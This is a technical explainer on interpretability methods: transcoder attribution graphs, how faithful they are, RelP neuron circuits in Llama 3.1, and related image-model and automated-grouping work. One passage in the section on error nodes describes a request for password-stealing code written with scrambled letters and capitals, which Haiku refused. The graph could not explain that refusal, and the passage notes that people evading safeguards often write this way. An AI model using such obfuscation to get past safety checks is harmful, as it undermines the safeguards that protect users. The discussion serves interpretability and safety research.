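3. At each layer and token position, they add back the difference between the real output and the prediction. This constant is an error node.

The local model now reproduces the original's output on this prompt exactly. Between one feature and the next, only additions and multiplications by fixed numbers remain, because an attention head with a frozen pattern simply mixes information in fixed proportions. The edge from feature s to feature t has the usual weight, activation times derivative:

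A(s → t) = a_s · w(s→t)

Here the derivative, w(s→t), sums the contributions of every route from the decoders of s to the encoder of t through the residual stream and the frozen heads. It excludes routes through other features, so the edge measures a direct effect. The edges into t add up to its preactivation, the input to the activation function that determines whether t fires.

For example, suppose an MLP writes 5 in some direction. One transcoder feature with an activation of 2 and a decoder weight of 1.5 writes 3, and another writes 1. The transcoder therefore predicts 4, and the error node supplies the missing 1. If a later feature reads this direction with a weight of 2, its preactivation is 10, and the three edges into it are 6, 2 and 2. A fifth of its input comes from the error node, which has no incoming edges, so nobody can trace that part further back.

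### Pruning and grouping

To decide which nodes to keep, Ameisen and colleagues calculate each node's indirect influence on the output. They take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the total entering the same target, so that the edges into each node sum to 1. Then they multiply along each path and add up the paths. If the matrix A holds the normalised edges and I is the identity matrix, this is

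B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

In the small network from earlier, with A = 2x, B = −x and y = 3A + B, the edges into y are 6 and −1. Normalizing their absolute values gives 6/7 and 1/7, so the influence on y is about 0.86 for neuron A, 0.14 for neuron B and 1 for x. By default, the algorithm keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then keeps the edges responsible for about 98% of the influence in the remaining graph. On one prompt, lowering the node threshold from 95% to 80% cut the graph from 236 nodes to 55.

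Because indirect influence uses absolute values, it measures how much passes through a node, which can differ greatly from the effect of changing that node. If B is −6x instead, the edges into y are 6 and −6, and x still has an influence of 1, although changing x no longer affects y.

The researchers then group related features by hand into supernodes, because one concept is often spread over many features. For example, they wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all twelve.

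A typical result is the graph for "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". Separate paths run from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote D, A and G in the right positions, and then to the output. The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly by changing attention patterns, which the graph treats as fixed.

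### Exact agreement on one prompt

The local model matches the original on its prompt no matter how bad the transcoder is, because the error nodes make up any difference. Suppose an MLP computes x², and x is 3, so the output is 9. A transcoder that computes 2x gives 6, and an error node of 3 brings the total to 9. A transcoder that always gives 0 would match just as well, with an error node of 9. If x changes to 4 and the error nodes stay fixed, the original gives 16, the first local model gives 8 + 3 = 11, and the second still gives 9. Ameisen and colleagues therefore define mechanistic faithfulness as how closely the two models agree when both receive the same perturbation.

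A transcoder with almost no error on its training data can also use the wrong mechanism. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, demonstrated this with a network that takes the absolute value of each number in a list separately:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Trained on random lists, a transcoder found this solution. Olah then made one particular list, with three 1s followed by zeros, account for 5% of the data. The transcoder developed a feature that responds to that list as a whole and writes all three 1s, because one active feature incurs less of a penalty than three.

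A feature of this kind might have the activation ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), which is 1 on the repeated list. If x₁ drops to 0.9, the original network lowers only the first output, but this feature lowers all three to 0.9. A graph for the repeated list would wrongly show each number influencing the other two outputs.

Olah also tried training the transcoder to match the original layer's slopes as well as its outputs, which almost eliminated the memorised feature. He calls these results very preliminary and doubts that matching the slopes exactly would be desirable in a real model, where features share neurons. But language models process plenty of repeated text, so the conditions for this failure are common.

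### Measuring mechanistic faithfulness

The simplest check is to remove the error nodes and run the replacement model by itself, with attention recalculated as usual. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on about 50% of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues had selected prompts that the original completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence, to leave out trivial cases. Errors can build up through every layer in this test, so 50% is respectable. But the test only compares outputs, and two different mechanisms can produce the same token.

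A more direct test compares the graph with ablations in the original model. The original model has no features, so ablating a feature there means removing its decoders' contribution from the real MLPs' outputs. Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts. A feature's indirect influence in the graph predicted the ablation's effect on the model's output better than direct edges or activations did. For pairs of features, the graph's influence and the measured effect had a Spearman correlation of 0.72, where 1 would mean that both rank the pairs in the same order.

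This is good evidence that the graphs show which features matter to which others. It is weaker evidence that the numbers on the arrows are right, because a Spearman correlation compares only rank order. Both quantities were also absolute values, so the signs weren't tested, and a graph with every excitatory arrow drawn as inhibitory would have scored the same 0.72.

The broadest test is to perturb the local replacement model and the original model in the same way and compare how their internal states change. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The normalised squared error was about 0.4, as expected for two changes of equal size with that similarity (2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4). When broken down by layer and type of perturbation, the similarity was around 60–80%.

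Further downstream, the directions gradually diverged and the sizes became drastically different. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation causes this, because the local model keeps dividing by the original value after a perturbation has changed the length of the residual stream vector.

Larger transcoders reconstructed the MLPs more accurately but were slightly less faithful under perturbation, so lower reconstruction error does not guarantee a more accurate graph. An arrow between neighbouring layers is also more trustworthy than a long chain of arrows, even if every arrow in the chain looks strong.

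### How the case studies could have failed

In the case studies, Ameisen and colleagues mostly tested specific claims by suppressing a group of features in the original model and checking whether the groups downstream responded as the graph predicted. Some of these predictions were almost certain to hold because of the method used, constrained patching, which calculates the altered MLP outputs in advance and holds them fixed up to a chosen layer. A feature within that range reads the altered outputs through the same fixed weights that were used to calculate the arrow's value. They acknowledge that direct interactions are "nearly forced to be confirmed", and that agreement is guaranteed if the chosen layer is the one where the target feature reads.

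Suppose a graph shows A exciting B, B exciting C, and C promoting a word. Suppressing A then lowers B almost automatically. The informative results are whether C also falls and whether the word becomes less likely, because those effects must pass through the original model's own MLPs.

Several other choices made confirmation easier. The graphs omit effects that work through changes in attention patterns, and the tests couldn't reveal these effects because the researchers froze attention patterns during the interventions too. They perturbed whole groups of features and mainly checked the direction of the response. They often used the layer that produced the largest effect, so the reported effect is a maximum rather than a typical value. They usually reversed features instead of setting them to zero, because setting them to zero often didn't change the answer. In the acronym example, reversing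 the feature for saying "A" in the second position had little effect unless they multiplied it by −5.

Lindsey and colleagues consider effects on the model's actual output the most important evidence, since these don't depend on how a feature is read from a patched layer. In one case, they tested a precise prediction that could have failed. Haiku had completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". The graph placed features for "rabbit" and "habit" on the line break, before the second line began. The researchers suppressed these features and added one for "green" at various positions, and the final word's probability changed only when they did so at the line break. They found such planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

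Arithmetic allows sharper predictions. For 36 + 59, the graph shows one pathway for the last digit and others for the rough size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for 9 should have given 92, but the answer was 91. The last-digit pathway seems to be separate from the others, since the tens digit stayed the same both times, but the graph didn't predict which last digit the suppression would produce.

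### Attention as an omitted variable

Freezing the attention patterns stops gradients from flowing through them, so the graph omits every path that runs through one. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt". Haiku predicts "Sally", and the graph shows edges from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but not why the model attended to that word. In simple models, an induction head attends to a word because the word before it matches the current one, as earlier methods had already shown.

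Suppose the head gives "Sally" an attention weight of 0.9 and the information there has a value of 2, so the head contributes 1.8. The graph attributes all 1.8 to "Sally" and nothing to the first "Aunt". If replacing the first "Aunt" with "Uncle" cut the weight to 0.1, the contribution would fall to 0.2. The arrow from "Sally" is correct while attention stays fixed, but the graph doesn't show that the first "Aunt" affects the attention weight.

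The omission is more serious in a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph attributes the answer "B" to a feature that responds to whatever follows "(b)", and leaves out how the model identified 1945 as correct. Further investigation found three features that fire on correct answers, and interventions showed that they play a crucial role, although how they direct attention was still partly guesswork.

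Later work tries to restore these paths. An attention score is the product of a query vector, from the position that is looking, and a key vector, from the position it looks at. Each vector is a sum of contributions from features, so the score is a sum over pairs:

score = sum, over query features i and key features j, of the contribution of i paired with j

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, used feature interactions to explain attention patterns and added them to attribution graphs. A 2026 article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online interpretability journal, describes the pair of features one would expect in a head that copies, with "current token is X" on the query side and "token after X" on the key side. With "Aunt" as X, this is the part missing from the first graph.

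With 100 active features at each position, any two positions have 10,000 feature pairs between them. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, look instead for a few low-dimensional components in which queries and keys align. Either way, explaining a score doesn't fully explain the attention weight, because the weights on all positions must sum to 1. If "Sally" scores 2 and the only other position scores 0, "Sally" gets a weight of 0.88. If the other score rises to 2, that weight falls to 0.5, even though the score for "Sally" is still 2.

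Anthropic's researchers have also tried replacing the attention layers. In the multitoken transcoders they describe in the Transformer Circuits Thread, each feature has its own attention pattern. But that pattern is a mixture of the original heads' patterns, so it doesn't explain why those heads attend where they do.

### Error nodes and inactive features

Error nodes resemble the residue D in Sewall Wright's diagrams, and they can dominate a graph. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for password-stealing code in a prompt with scrambled letters and capitals, and Haiku refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers couldn't trace what had activated the refusal features. The transcoder had probably been trained on little text of this kind. This is a concern for safety work because people trying to get around a model's safeguards often write in unusual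 ways.

The graphs also omit inactive features by default. An inactive feature has a_s = 0, so all its outgoing edges are zero, but its inactivity may be the reason for an answer. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and features for familiar names suppress them. When Haiku makes up an answer about someone it has no information about, the explanation includes whatever suppressed those features. The researchers found these inactive features by comparing pairs of prompts about known and unknown people, such as Michael Jordan and an invented "Michael Batkin", and focusing on features active on at least one prompt in each pair. This method works when researchers already suspect which contrast matters. Searching tens of millions of inactive features without that starting point remains an open problem.

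### Steps that cross-layer features skip

Networks often strengthen the same information over many layers. Transcoders trained separately for each layer represent this as a chain of similar features. A cross-layer transcoder can instead use one feature that writes to all those layers, which makes the graph easier to read but can also hide an interaction.

On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contained a path of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer graph collapsed into features in layer 1. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and Copenhagen and Denmark features then keep reinforcing each other. If this also happens in the original model, the cross-layer graph is wrong about the mechanism, as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge, because it counts a path with several steps as a direct effect.

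Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, argue that training rewards this kind of shortcut. They built a network with known weights that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where every input is 1 or −1 and XOR means that the two inputs differ. The first layer computes

e = ReLU(a − b − 1)  f = ReLU(b − a − 1)  g = ReLU(c − d − 1)  h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

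and the second computes

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If both pairs differ, two of the four intermediate values are 1 and i = 1. If only one pair differs, i = 0.

Both kinds of transcoder, trained on all 16 possible inputs, reproduced the outputs perfectly. The per-layer transcoder's second layer read the intermediate values, as the real network does. The cross-layer transcoder used no second-layer features. Its eight active first-layer features, including one for each of the four inputs that make the expression true, worked as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly. Its graph implies that cutting the connection between the layers would leave the answer intact, but in the real network that cut destroys the answer.

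The cause is the penalty on active features, which for each feature is proportional to

tanh(c × length of all its decoders joined into one vector × activation)

Suppose c times the activation is 1 and each decoder has a length of 1. One feature that writes to four layers has a joint length of √4 = 2 and a penalty of tanh(2) = 0.96. Four features that write to one layer each have a total penalty of 4 × tanh(1) = 3.05. Having one feature write to more layers therefore adds a much lower penalty than activating new features there.

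A reader of the blog version suggested testing the toy transcoders on inputs other than 1 and −1, arguing that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it predicts behaviour wrongly. Lange replied that two models can multiply every pair of numbers correctly by different methods, so faithfulness requires more than correct behaviour on new inputs. Lange's standard seems right for a graph meant to describe intermediate steps, and cutting the connection between the layers tests whether the graph describes those steps correctly.

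It is less clear how often this happens in language models. In GPT-2 small, Lange and colleagues found that the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while jointly trained per-layer transcoders had similar numbers across layers. In Google's Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the positive contributions to the top answer came from the first two layers in cross-layer graphs, but were spread over all layers in per-layer graphs.

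The two methods also produced different explanations of how Gemma recites the MIT software licence, where "sell" follows a list of other verbs. The per-layer graph combined features for forms of "sell" with features for lists of present-tense verbs. Suppressing the verb-list features made the model output "selling", and on an invented licence it also turned verbs into their "-ing" forms. The cross-layer graph had no counterpart to these features and made the recitation look like pure memorisation.

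The steering results are good evidence that the verb features correspond to something the model uses. Lange and colleagues still accept that the cross-layer account could be right, since nobody knows the true circuit. The two Gemma transcoders also came from different research groups, so other differences in training may have contributed. Lange and colleagues propose penalising each decoder's length separately, so that four decoders would incur about the same penalty as four features. Another reader tried this on Qwen 3 models and saw little change in how active features were spread over the layers, which suggests that the length calculation isn't the only cause.

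### Ablation tests in image generators

*DifFRACT* applies the same approach to FLUX.1 [schnell], which turns random noise into an image in four steps. The model processes the prompt and the image in two streams that exchange information through attention. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov trained a separate transcoder for each of the first 16 layers in each stream, so no feature skips layers. Each of their graphs explains the preactivation of one feature at one step, not an entire image.

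Anthropic's ablation test was in some ways stricter than its case studies of Haiku. The researchers took the 30 most influential features in each of 86 graphs, removed one feature at a time at a single position, and measured the change in the other 29. They did this in the original model, so attention and normalisation could respond, and they did not adjust the strength of the ablation or search for the best layer. However, they compared only the sizes of the effects, and the graphs came from their own case studies rather than a random sample.

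| Type of feature explained | Share of preactivation from features | Share from error nodes | Mean Spearman correlation with ablation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture (51 graphs) | 46% | 30% | 0.68 | 0.35 to 0.90 |
| Text (35 graphs) | 84% | 3.5% | 0.55 | 0.32 to 0.73 |

The picture graphs did almost as well as the language model graphs, which scored 0.72, though the two tests differed somewhat. The text graphs accounted for far more of what they were meant to explain than the picture graphs did, but they predicted the effects of ablations less well, so a small share of error nodes is not enough to make a graph's causal claims reliable. On two other image generators, graphs for picture features had mean correlations of 0.62 and 0.58.

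In the graphs, the share of influence coming from the text stream fell from 89.9% at the first step to 5.4% at the last, which implies that changing text features should affect the finished picture only in early steps. Suppressing the text features for "cat" removed the cat from 72.2% of pictures when done during the first two steps and from none when done during the last two. Raters judged the pictures without knowing which intervention had produced them.

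*DifFRACT* also partly explains why a feature is inactive. Its graphs break down the preactivation, which exists even when the feature doesn't fire, so they can include negative influences that keep it off. One text feature, active on the word "dog", had many negative edges to cat features. Reversing this text feature on dog prompts never produced a cat, and suppressing the dog features produced one in 1 picture out of 36. Doing both produced a cat in 36.1% of pictures, even though the dog features were suppressed less strongly. Because the combined test changed both the strength of the intervention and the set of features, it doesn't isolate the text feature's contribution, but it supports the graph's indication that the text feature helps suppress the cat features.

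Mazur and colleagues then compared the graph with simpler ways of choosing which features to suppress. FLUX tends to make a stop sign red even when the prompt asks for a white one. They suppressed a feature for red together with three others, chosen either from the graph or because they tended to be active at the same time as the red feature. Over 240 pictures, suppressing features chosen from the graph gave the requested colour in 82.1%, against 76.7% for features chosen by the simpler methods, a difference that was not statistically significant. Using the graph made the object unrecognisable less often, in 13.8% of pictures against 21.7%. The graph had a clearer advantage on FLUX.1 [dev], a related model, where it corrected the colour in 81.9% of the pictures that had come out red, against 62.7%, as judged by a vision-language model.

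## A graph of real neurons: Llama 3.1 and the capital of Texas

A graph of transcoder features describes a network only as well as the transcoder approximates it. Arora and colleagues avoid this problem in their Llama graph for Dallas by using the network's own neurons as nodes. They found that circuits of neurons could be as small and as faithful as circuits of learned features, although many researchers had assumed that single neurons were too hard to interpret. The nodes in such a graph are exact, but the arrows still depend on a simplified calculation of slopes.

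### Which numbers to call neurons

Earlier comparisons had favoured learned features over neurons by a wide margin. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) repeated a test by Marks and colleagues on subject-verb agreement in Pythia 70M. About 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took roughly 1,500 neurons to account for half.

Arora and colleagues attribute much of this gap to the choice of what to call a neuron. For each neuron, Llama's MLP calculates two weighted sums of the residual stream, z and u, and combines them:

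activation: h = SiLU(z) × u, where SiLU(z) = z × σ(z)

Here σ(z) is a number between 0 and 1 that rises with z. A matrix called the down projection then turns a layer's 14,336 activations into the 4,096 numbers that the MLP adds to the residual stream. Arora and colleagues use the activations as neurons, whereas earlier work used the 4,096 outputs.

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 and an output weight of 0.5 for each of the residual stream's 4,096 coordinates, so it adds 1 to every coordinate. A circuit needs only one unit to describe what this neuron does if its units are activations, but 4,096 if they are output coordinates. Arora and colleagues suggest that activations are the more natural units because the nonlinearity acts on each activation separately, which encourages the network to keep different information in different activations, while nothing comparable singles out the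 output coordinates.

Circuits of activations in Llama 3.1 8B, scored with integrated gradients, were about one hundredth the size of circuits of outputs that performed as well, but still somewhat larger than circuits of features. Changing the scoring method eliminated the remaining difference in size.

### What RelP holds constant

The new scoring method is relevance patching (RelP), which the two groups developed at the same time. It resembles attribution patching, but its backward pass uses the rules of layer-wise relevance propagation, which treat parts of some operations as constants.

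| Operation | What the network calculates | What RelP does in the backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Divides the vector by its typical size | Holds the divisor constant |
| SiLU | z × σ(z) | Holds σ(z) constant |
| Attention | Mixes information from several positions in certain proportions | Holds the proportions constant |
| Gated product | SiLU(z) × u | Halves both slopes |

RelP leaves the forward pass alone, so the model gives its normal answer and only the slopes differ from the true ones.

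For SiLU, the altered slope, which holds σ(z) constant, correctly gives the effect of setting z to zero. At z = 2, σ(z) is about 0.88 and SiLU(z) is 1.76. The altered slope is therefore 0.88, and multiplying it by z gives an attribution of 1.76, exactly how much the output falls when z goes to zero. With the true slope of 1.09, activation times gradient gives 2.18, more than the whole output. However, the altered slope gives the wrong effect for a small change in z, which depends on the true slope.

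Normalisation illustrates both a strength and a weakness of RelP. For a vector with two entries, 3 and 4, the root mean square is 3.54, so normalisation changes the first entry to 3 / 3.54 = 0.85. Ordinary activation times gradient attributes 0.54 of this output to the first entry and −0.54 to the second, which add up to zero instead of 0.85. RelP attributes 0.85 to the first entry and 0 to the second, which add up to the output. But setting the second entry to zero would reduce the divisor and raise the first output to 1.41, an effect that RelP leaves out. One neuron usually has little influence on the length of a vector with 4,096 entries, so this omission should matter more when researchers remove many neurons at once.

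Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP with real patching on 100 pairs of sentences about who gave what to whom. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with patching was 0.956 for RelP and 0.006 for attribution patching. RelP also did better in the seven other models they tested, though the gains were smaller for attention outputs. The MLP scores are for whole layers at each position, not single neurons, and halving every estimate would not change the correlation. GPT-2's MLPs also have no gated product, so the GPT-2 Large result doesn't test the halving of slopes.

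Using real neurons removes reconstruction error, so the graph needs no error nodes, and none of its units can represent a mechanism that exists only in a transcoder. Researchers also don't have to train a second model, which makes it practical to trace the same network at many stages of its training. But RelP linearises the network in much the same way as Anthropic's method, so its graphs also leave out how the attention patterns arise.

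### The half rule

The half rule halves the slopes of a product so that the factors' attributions sum to the product. A neuron's activation is h = g · u, where g = SiLU(z). If g = 2 and u = 3, then h = 6. The slope is 3 with respect to g and 2 with respect to u, so activation times gradient attributes 6 to each factor, for a total of 12. Halving the slopes reduces each attribution to 3 and the total to 6, which equals h.

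| | g | u | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation times gradient | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| The same with the half rule | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Drop in h when this factor alone goes to zero | 6 | 6 | 12 |

The ordinary gradient gives each factor a score of 6, which counts the activation twice. The half rule gives each factor 3, so the scores sum to 6 and satisfy conservation. But zeroing either factor removes all 6, as the ordinary gradient correctly predicts, so the halved scores are wrong about both ablations. Integrated gradients from a baseline of zero would also give 3 and 3.

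The doubling would be a problem because both factors depend on the same residual stream. With σ(z) held constant, doubling everything in the stream doubles g and u and so quadruples h. Arora and colleagues use a theorem of Euler's to show that activation times gradient is then twice the true value. The doubling would recur at every gated MLP along a path, so a path through five of them would be given 32 times its true value. They prove that the half rule prevents this.

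The proof applies to the whole residual stream, and the result for a single source can be quite different. Suppose two sources, s₁ and s₂, each supply half of g and half of u. RelP gives each source a score of 3. Setting s₁ to zero lowers g to 1 and u to 1.5, so h falls from 6 to 1.5, a drop of 4.5. A source that supplies 1% of each factor gets a score of 0.06, but removing it lowers h by about 0.12, so the score is about half the actual effect. Single neurons usually supply small shares like this.

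The half rule halves a path's contribution at each gated MLP it passes through, so it lowers the scores of neurons that act through many later MLPs relative to those that write almost directly to the output. This can change the ranking of neurons, whereas lowering every score by the same factor would not. Checking conservation doesn't reveal the problem, because the sum is correct either way. The remedy is to ablate the chosen neurons in the original network, as Arora and colleagues did.

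### Two hundred neurons for subject-verb agreement

Arora and colleagues tested the scores on four kinds of sentence, from "The parents" to "The athlete that the managers like". They paired each sentence with a version of it so that one subject is singular and the other plural. For each kind, they kept the neurons that scored highest on 300 pairs, mean-ablated all the others, and measured the model's preference for the correct verb form on 40 held-out pairs.

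With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect circuit faithfulness and circuit completeness, averaged over the four kinds of sentence. The same neuron at two token positions counts as two units. "The secretaries near the cars" has six positions, including a start marker, so Llama has about 2.75 million units on this sentence, and 200 is fewer than one in 10,000 of them.

The circuit doesn't do the task by itself. Only MLP neurons were candidates for ablation, so the attention heads kept running and could still carry information from the subject to the verb's position. Because faithfulness is measured from the level of the fully ablated model, a score near 1 means that 200 neurons restore nearly all of what the MLP neurons contribute to telling singular from plural. (Researchers also suspect that ablation scores flatter small circuits of this kind.)

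The features in this comparison came from Llama Scope, a public set of sparse autoencoders for this model. Arora and colleagues included error nodes in the feature circuits if the nodes scored highly enough. RelP slightly improved the circuits of features trained on MLP outputs but not those of features trained on the residual stream. RelP needed one backward pass, while integrated gradients needed ten. Neuron circuits needed about as few units as feature circuits on this benchmark, which covers one simple grammatical rule. Tests on two Gemma 2 models gave similar results.

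Arora and colleagues also scored neurons on single sentences instead of pairs, with zero as the baseline. Activations still gave much smaller circuits than outputs, and RelP still needed fewer neurons than integrated gradients. This matters for ordinary text, where researchers often have no obvious comparison sentence.

They also looked at 500 units chosen for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars". At the subject and the following preposition, the top units were mostly middle-layer neurons that respond to singular or plural nouns, including one that fires on plural nouns in several languages. At the last word before the verb, they were mostly final-layer neurons related to the verb's form. One would expect this order if the model first encodes the subject's number and later uses it.

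RelP's advantage is less clear for larger components. Arora and colleagues tested it on Llama 3.1 8B using the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. They measured how far a circuit's faithfulness was from 1, averaged over circuits of different sizes, so lower scores are better. RelP and plain edge attribution patching both have an average score of 0.08, although Arora and colleagues call RelP the best attribution method on the benchmark. Averaging the five published task scores gives 0.084 for RelP and 0.080 for edge attribution patching.

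### Comparing neurons with transcoders

Transcoders overlap with neurons more than their design suggests. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They looked for features that read from and write to nearly the same directions as a single neuron. Such features were a minority of each transcoder, but they typically accounted for about half of all feature activity in late layers. For all but one transcoder, they also made up at least 40% of the attribution graph nodes in the last third of the layers.

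These neuron-like features also best matched the network's real behaviour under small changes. In Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared all the slopes of a transcoder with those of the MLP it imitates. The overall similarity was only about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. The neuron-like features alone reached the same 0.3, while all the other features together reached about 0.05. This favours using neurons as the nodes of a graph whose arrows are slopes, though the test covers only small changes, not ablations.

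Shabalin and Piotrowski also built neuron graphs with RelP and measured how much of the influence on the output passed through the units they kept. With 10 to 100 units per token, neurons scored lower than Google's Gemma Scope transcoders but at least as high as another type of transcoder. A graph of every neuron would be missing nothing, but a readable graph includes very few, and the neurons it drops leave a gap much like the one that error nodes fill in a transcoder graph.

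### Ranking the edges

To get the edges of the graph, Arora and colleagues used RelP to calculate each important neuron's direct and total effects on later ones. They stopped gradients at the MLP layers in between when calculating direct effects, but not total effects.

Suppose neuron s raises neuron t by 2 directly and by 3 through neuron m. If m is in the graph, putting the total effect of 5 on the arrow from s to t counts the route through m twice, because m's own arrows already include it. Stopping the gradient at m gives the correct value of 2. But if m is not in the graph, stopping the gradient there omits the effect of 3 through m. Whether to stop the gradient therefore depends on how many of the intermediate neurons are in the graph.

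In the test, ranking edges by direct effects worked better than ranking them by total effects or by integrated gradients. Arora and colleagues report over 80% faithfulness with about 10⁵ edges, which they describe as 10% of the candidates. These figures don't quite match, because the 1,000 neurons they started with form 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs, in line with their stated maximum of 5 × 10⁵ candidate edges. 100,000 edges would be about 20% of that, and 10% would be about 50,000. The true share may be higher still, since two neurons in the same layer can't influence each other directly and so shouldn't count as candidates.

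To evaluate the edges, they cut them in the graph, not in the running network. When a neuron lost all its incoming or all its outgoing edges, they removed it from the circuit and set it to its average, as before. The remaining neurons kept all their real connections, including those cut from the graph. The edges therefore affect the score only by determining which neurons stay in the circuit.

By this measure, even 50,000 edges chosen at random should do well, because the 1,000 neurons would have about 50 incoming and 50 outgoing edges each on average, and few would drop out. Arora and colleagues compared their three rankings with each other but not with a random one. Any 50,000 edges must also involve at least 317 neurons, more than the 200 or so that scored nearly perfectly when chosen by their own scores. The formulas for the edges use a baseline of zero rather than paired sentences, so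 the two results may not be strictly comparable. The experiment is fair evidence that direct effects are better than total effects for identifying which neurons belong together in a circuit. It doesn't establish that the network relies on the particular connections drawn in the graph, which would take edge patching to show.

### From Dallas to Austin

For the question about Dallas, Arora and colleagues used the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B and had it continue from the word "Answer:". They scored each neuron by its contribution to the sum of the five highest logits and kept those that contributed at least 0.5% of that sum.

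With this target, a neuron that adds 1 to all five logits gets a high score, although it doesn't change which of the five is most likely. The scores aren't shares of a whole. The absolute scores of the 257 neurons that passed the threshold add up to at least 257 × 0.5% = 128.5% of the total. They can exceed 100% because two neurons on the same path both get credit for it, and because negative scores can offset positive ones in the total.

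The graph leaves out 12 neurons that appeared in every dataset traced, at many token positions. These neurons are always active, so they seemed not to be specific to capitals. Omitting them makes the graph easier to read, but doesn't show that the model could answer without them.

They sorted the 23 neurons they had picked by hand into six groups:

| Group | Neurons | Examples of what they respond to |
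|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | The word in English or other languages; Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | The word in English or other languages; statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | Mainly Houston; various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | Texas |
| Say a capital | 4 | Contexts that mention capitals |
| Say Austin | 3 | One responds to words ending in "un" |

The groups matched those in Anthropic's graph for a different model, which Arora and colleagues found striking. The match is less surprising because they already knew Anthropic's result when they chose the neurons, and they looked for ones with meaningful descriptions. This made them unlikely to notice if the other 234 neurons supported a different account.

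The descriptions can also miss what a neuron does. A language model wrote 20 candidate descriptions for each neuron, and another model selected the one that best helped it predict the neuron's activations. In a separate study of 10,000 addition problems, Arora and colleagues found a neuron that responds to sums ending in 1. When they compared a sum ending in 1 with another sum, the neuron's score was higher for the one ending in 1 in 99.9% of cases. The neuron's description mentions the word "and" before lists, so someone choosing neurons by their descriptions would have missed it.

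To test the groups, they multiplied the activation of every neuron in a group by a number α and looked at the model's top answer. An α of 0 removes the activity, 1 leaves it unchanged, and negative values reverse its sign. They selected one α between −4 and 4 for each group. Scaling five of the six groups changed the top answer in a way that fitted their labels. For example, suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name the capital of another state.

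Choosing the strength separately for each group makes changing the answer easier, because each group is tried at many strengths, some far outside the normal range. The "state" group still failed to change the top answer. Its neurons may raise several of the five candidate answers together, or other neurons may compensate for them. In either case, their high scores did not mean that the answer depended on them.

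### One neuron across fifty questions

A test on the strongest "say a capital" neuron, neuron 8079 in layer 23, avoids some of these problems. Arora and colleagues multiplied the neuron's activation by the same series of values from 0 to 2 on 50 questions about different cities. They recorded the probabilities of the capital, the state and the city named in the question. Steering this neuron alone could change the top answer from the capital to the state for most of the questions.

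Here they used the same modest strengths throughout and tested many more prompts than the one behind the Dallas graph. The result is good evidence that this neuron helps the model name capitals in general, but weaker evidence that the model first works out the state. In later tests on the Dallas question, "Texas" was usually the second most likely answer anyway, so anything that suppressed capitals might have made it the most likely.

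These interventions changed neurons and recorded only the final answer, so none of them tested the arrow from Dallas to Texas. Suppose the Texas neurons got their information from an attention head instead of the Dallas neurons, and both groups promoted "Austin" separately. Steering either group would still have changed the answer. To distinguish these cases, researchers would have to suppress the Dallas neurons and check whether the Texas neurons became less active, as Anthropic's researchers did with groups of features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the Llama graph, the sequence from Dallas to Texas to Austin is inferred from calculated weights and the order of the layers.

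### What ADAG automates

*ADAG*, published in April 2026 by the same group, replaces the manual grouping and labelling. It gives every neuron two profiles, one of how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activation and one of how much the neuron contributed to each candidate answer. Neurons are usually labelled from the text on which they fire most strongly, but nearby text often isn't enough to explain why they fire. In a sample of 128 neurons from each layer, the eight preceding tokens explained the neurons' activity well only in the first three layers.

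The system groups neurons whose input and output profiles are both similar. For each pair of neurons, it measures the similarity of the inputs and of the outputs on a scale from −1 to 1, sets negative values to zero, and takes the harmonic mean of the two. If the similarities are 0.9 for inputs and 0.1 for outputs, the harmonic mean is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.5. Neurons that respond to the same words but push the answer in opposite directions therefore go into different groups.

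Language models then write candidate descriptions of each group and try to predict the group's profile from each description. On eight groups that people had assembled for the Dallas question, the best of 20 machine-written descriptions did about as well as an expert's for inputs (an average correlation of 0.77 against 0.78) and much better for outputs (0.81 against 0.65). But Claude Haiku 4.5 both wrote the output descriptions and made the predictions from them, and it may predict better from its own wording.

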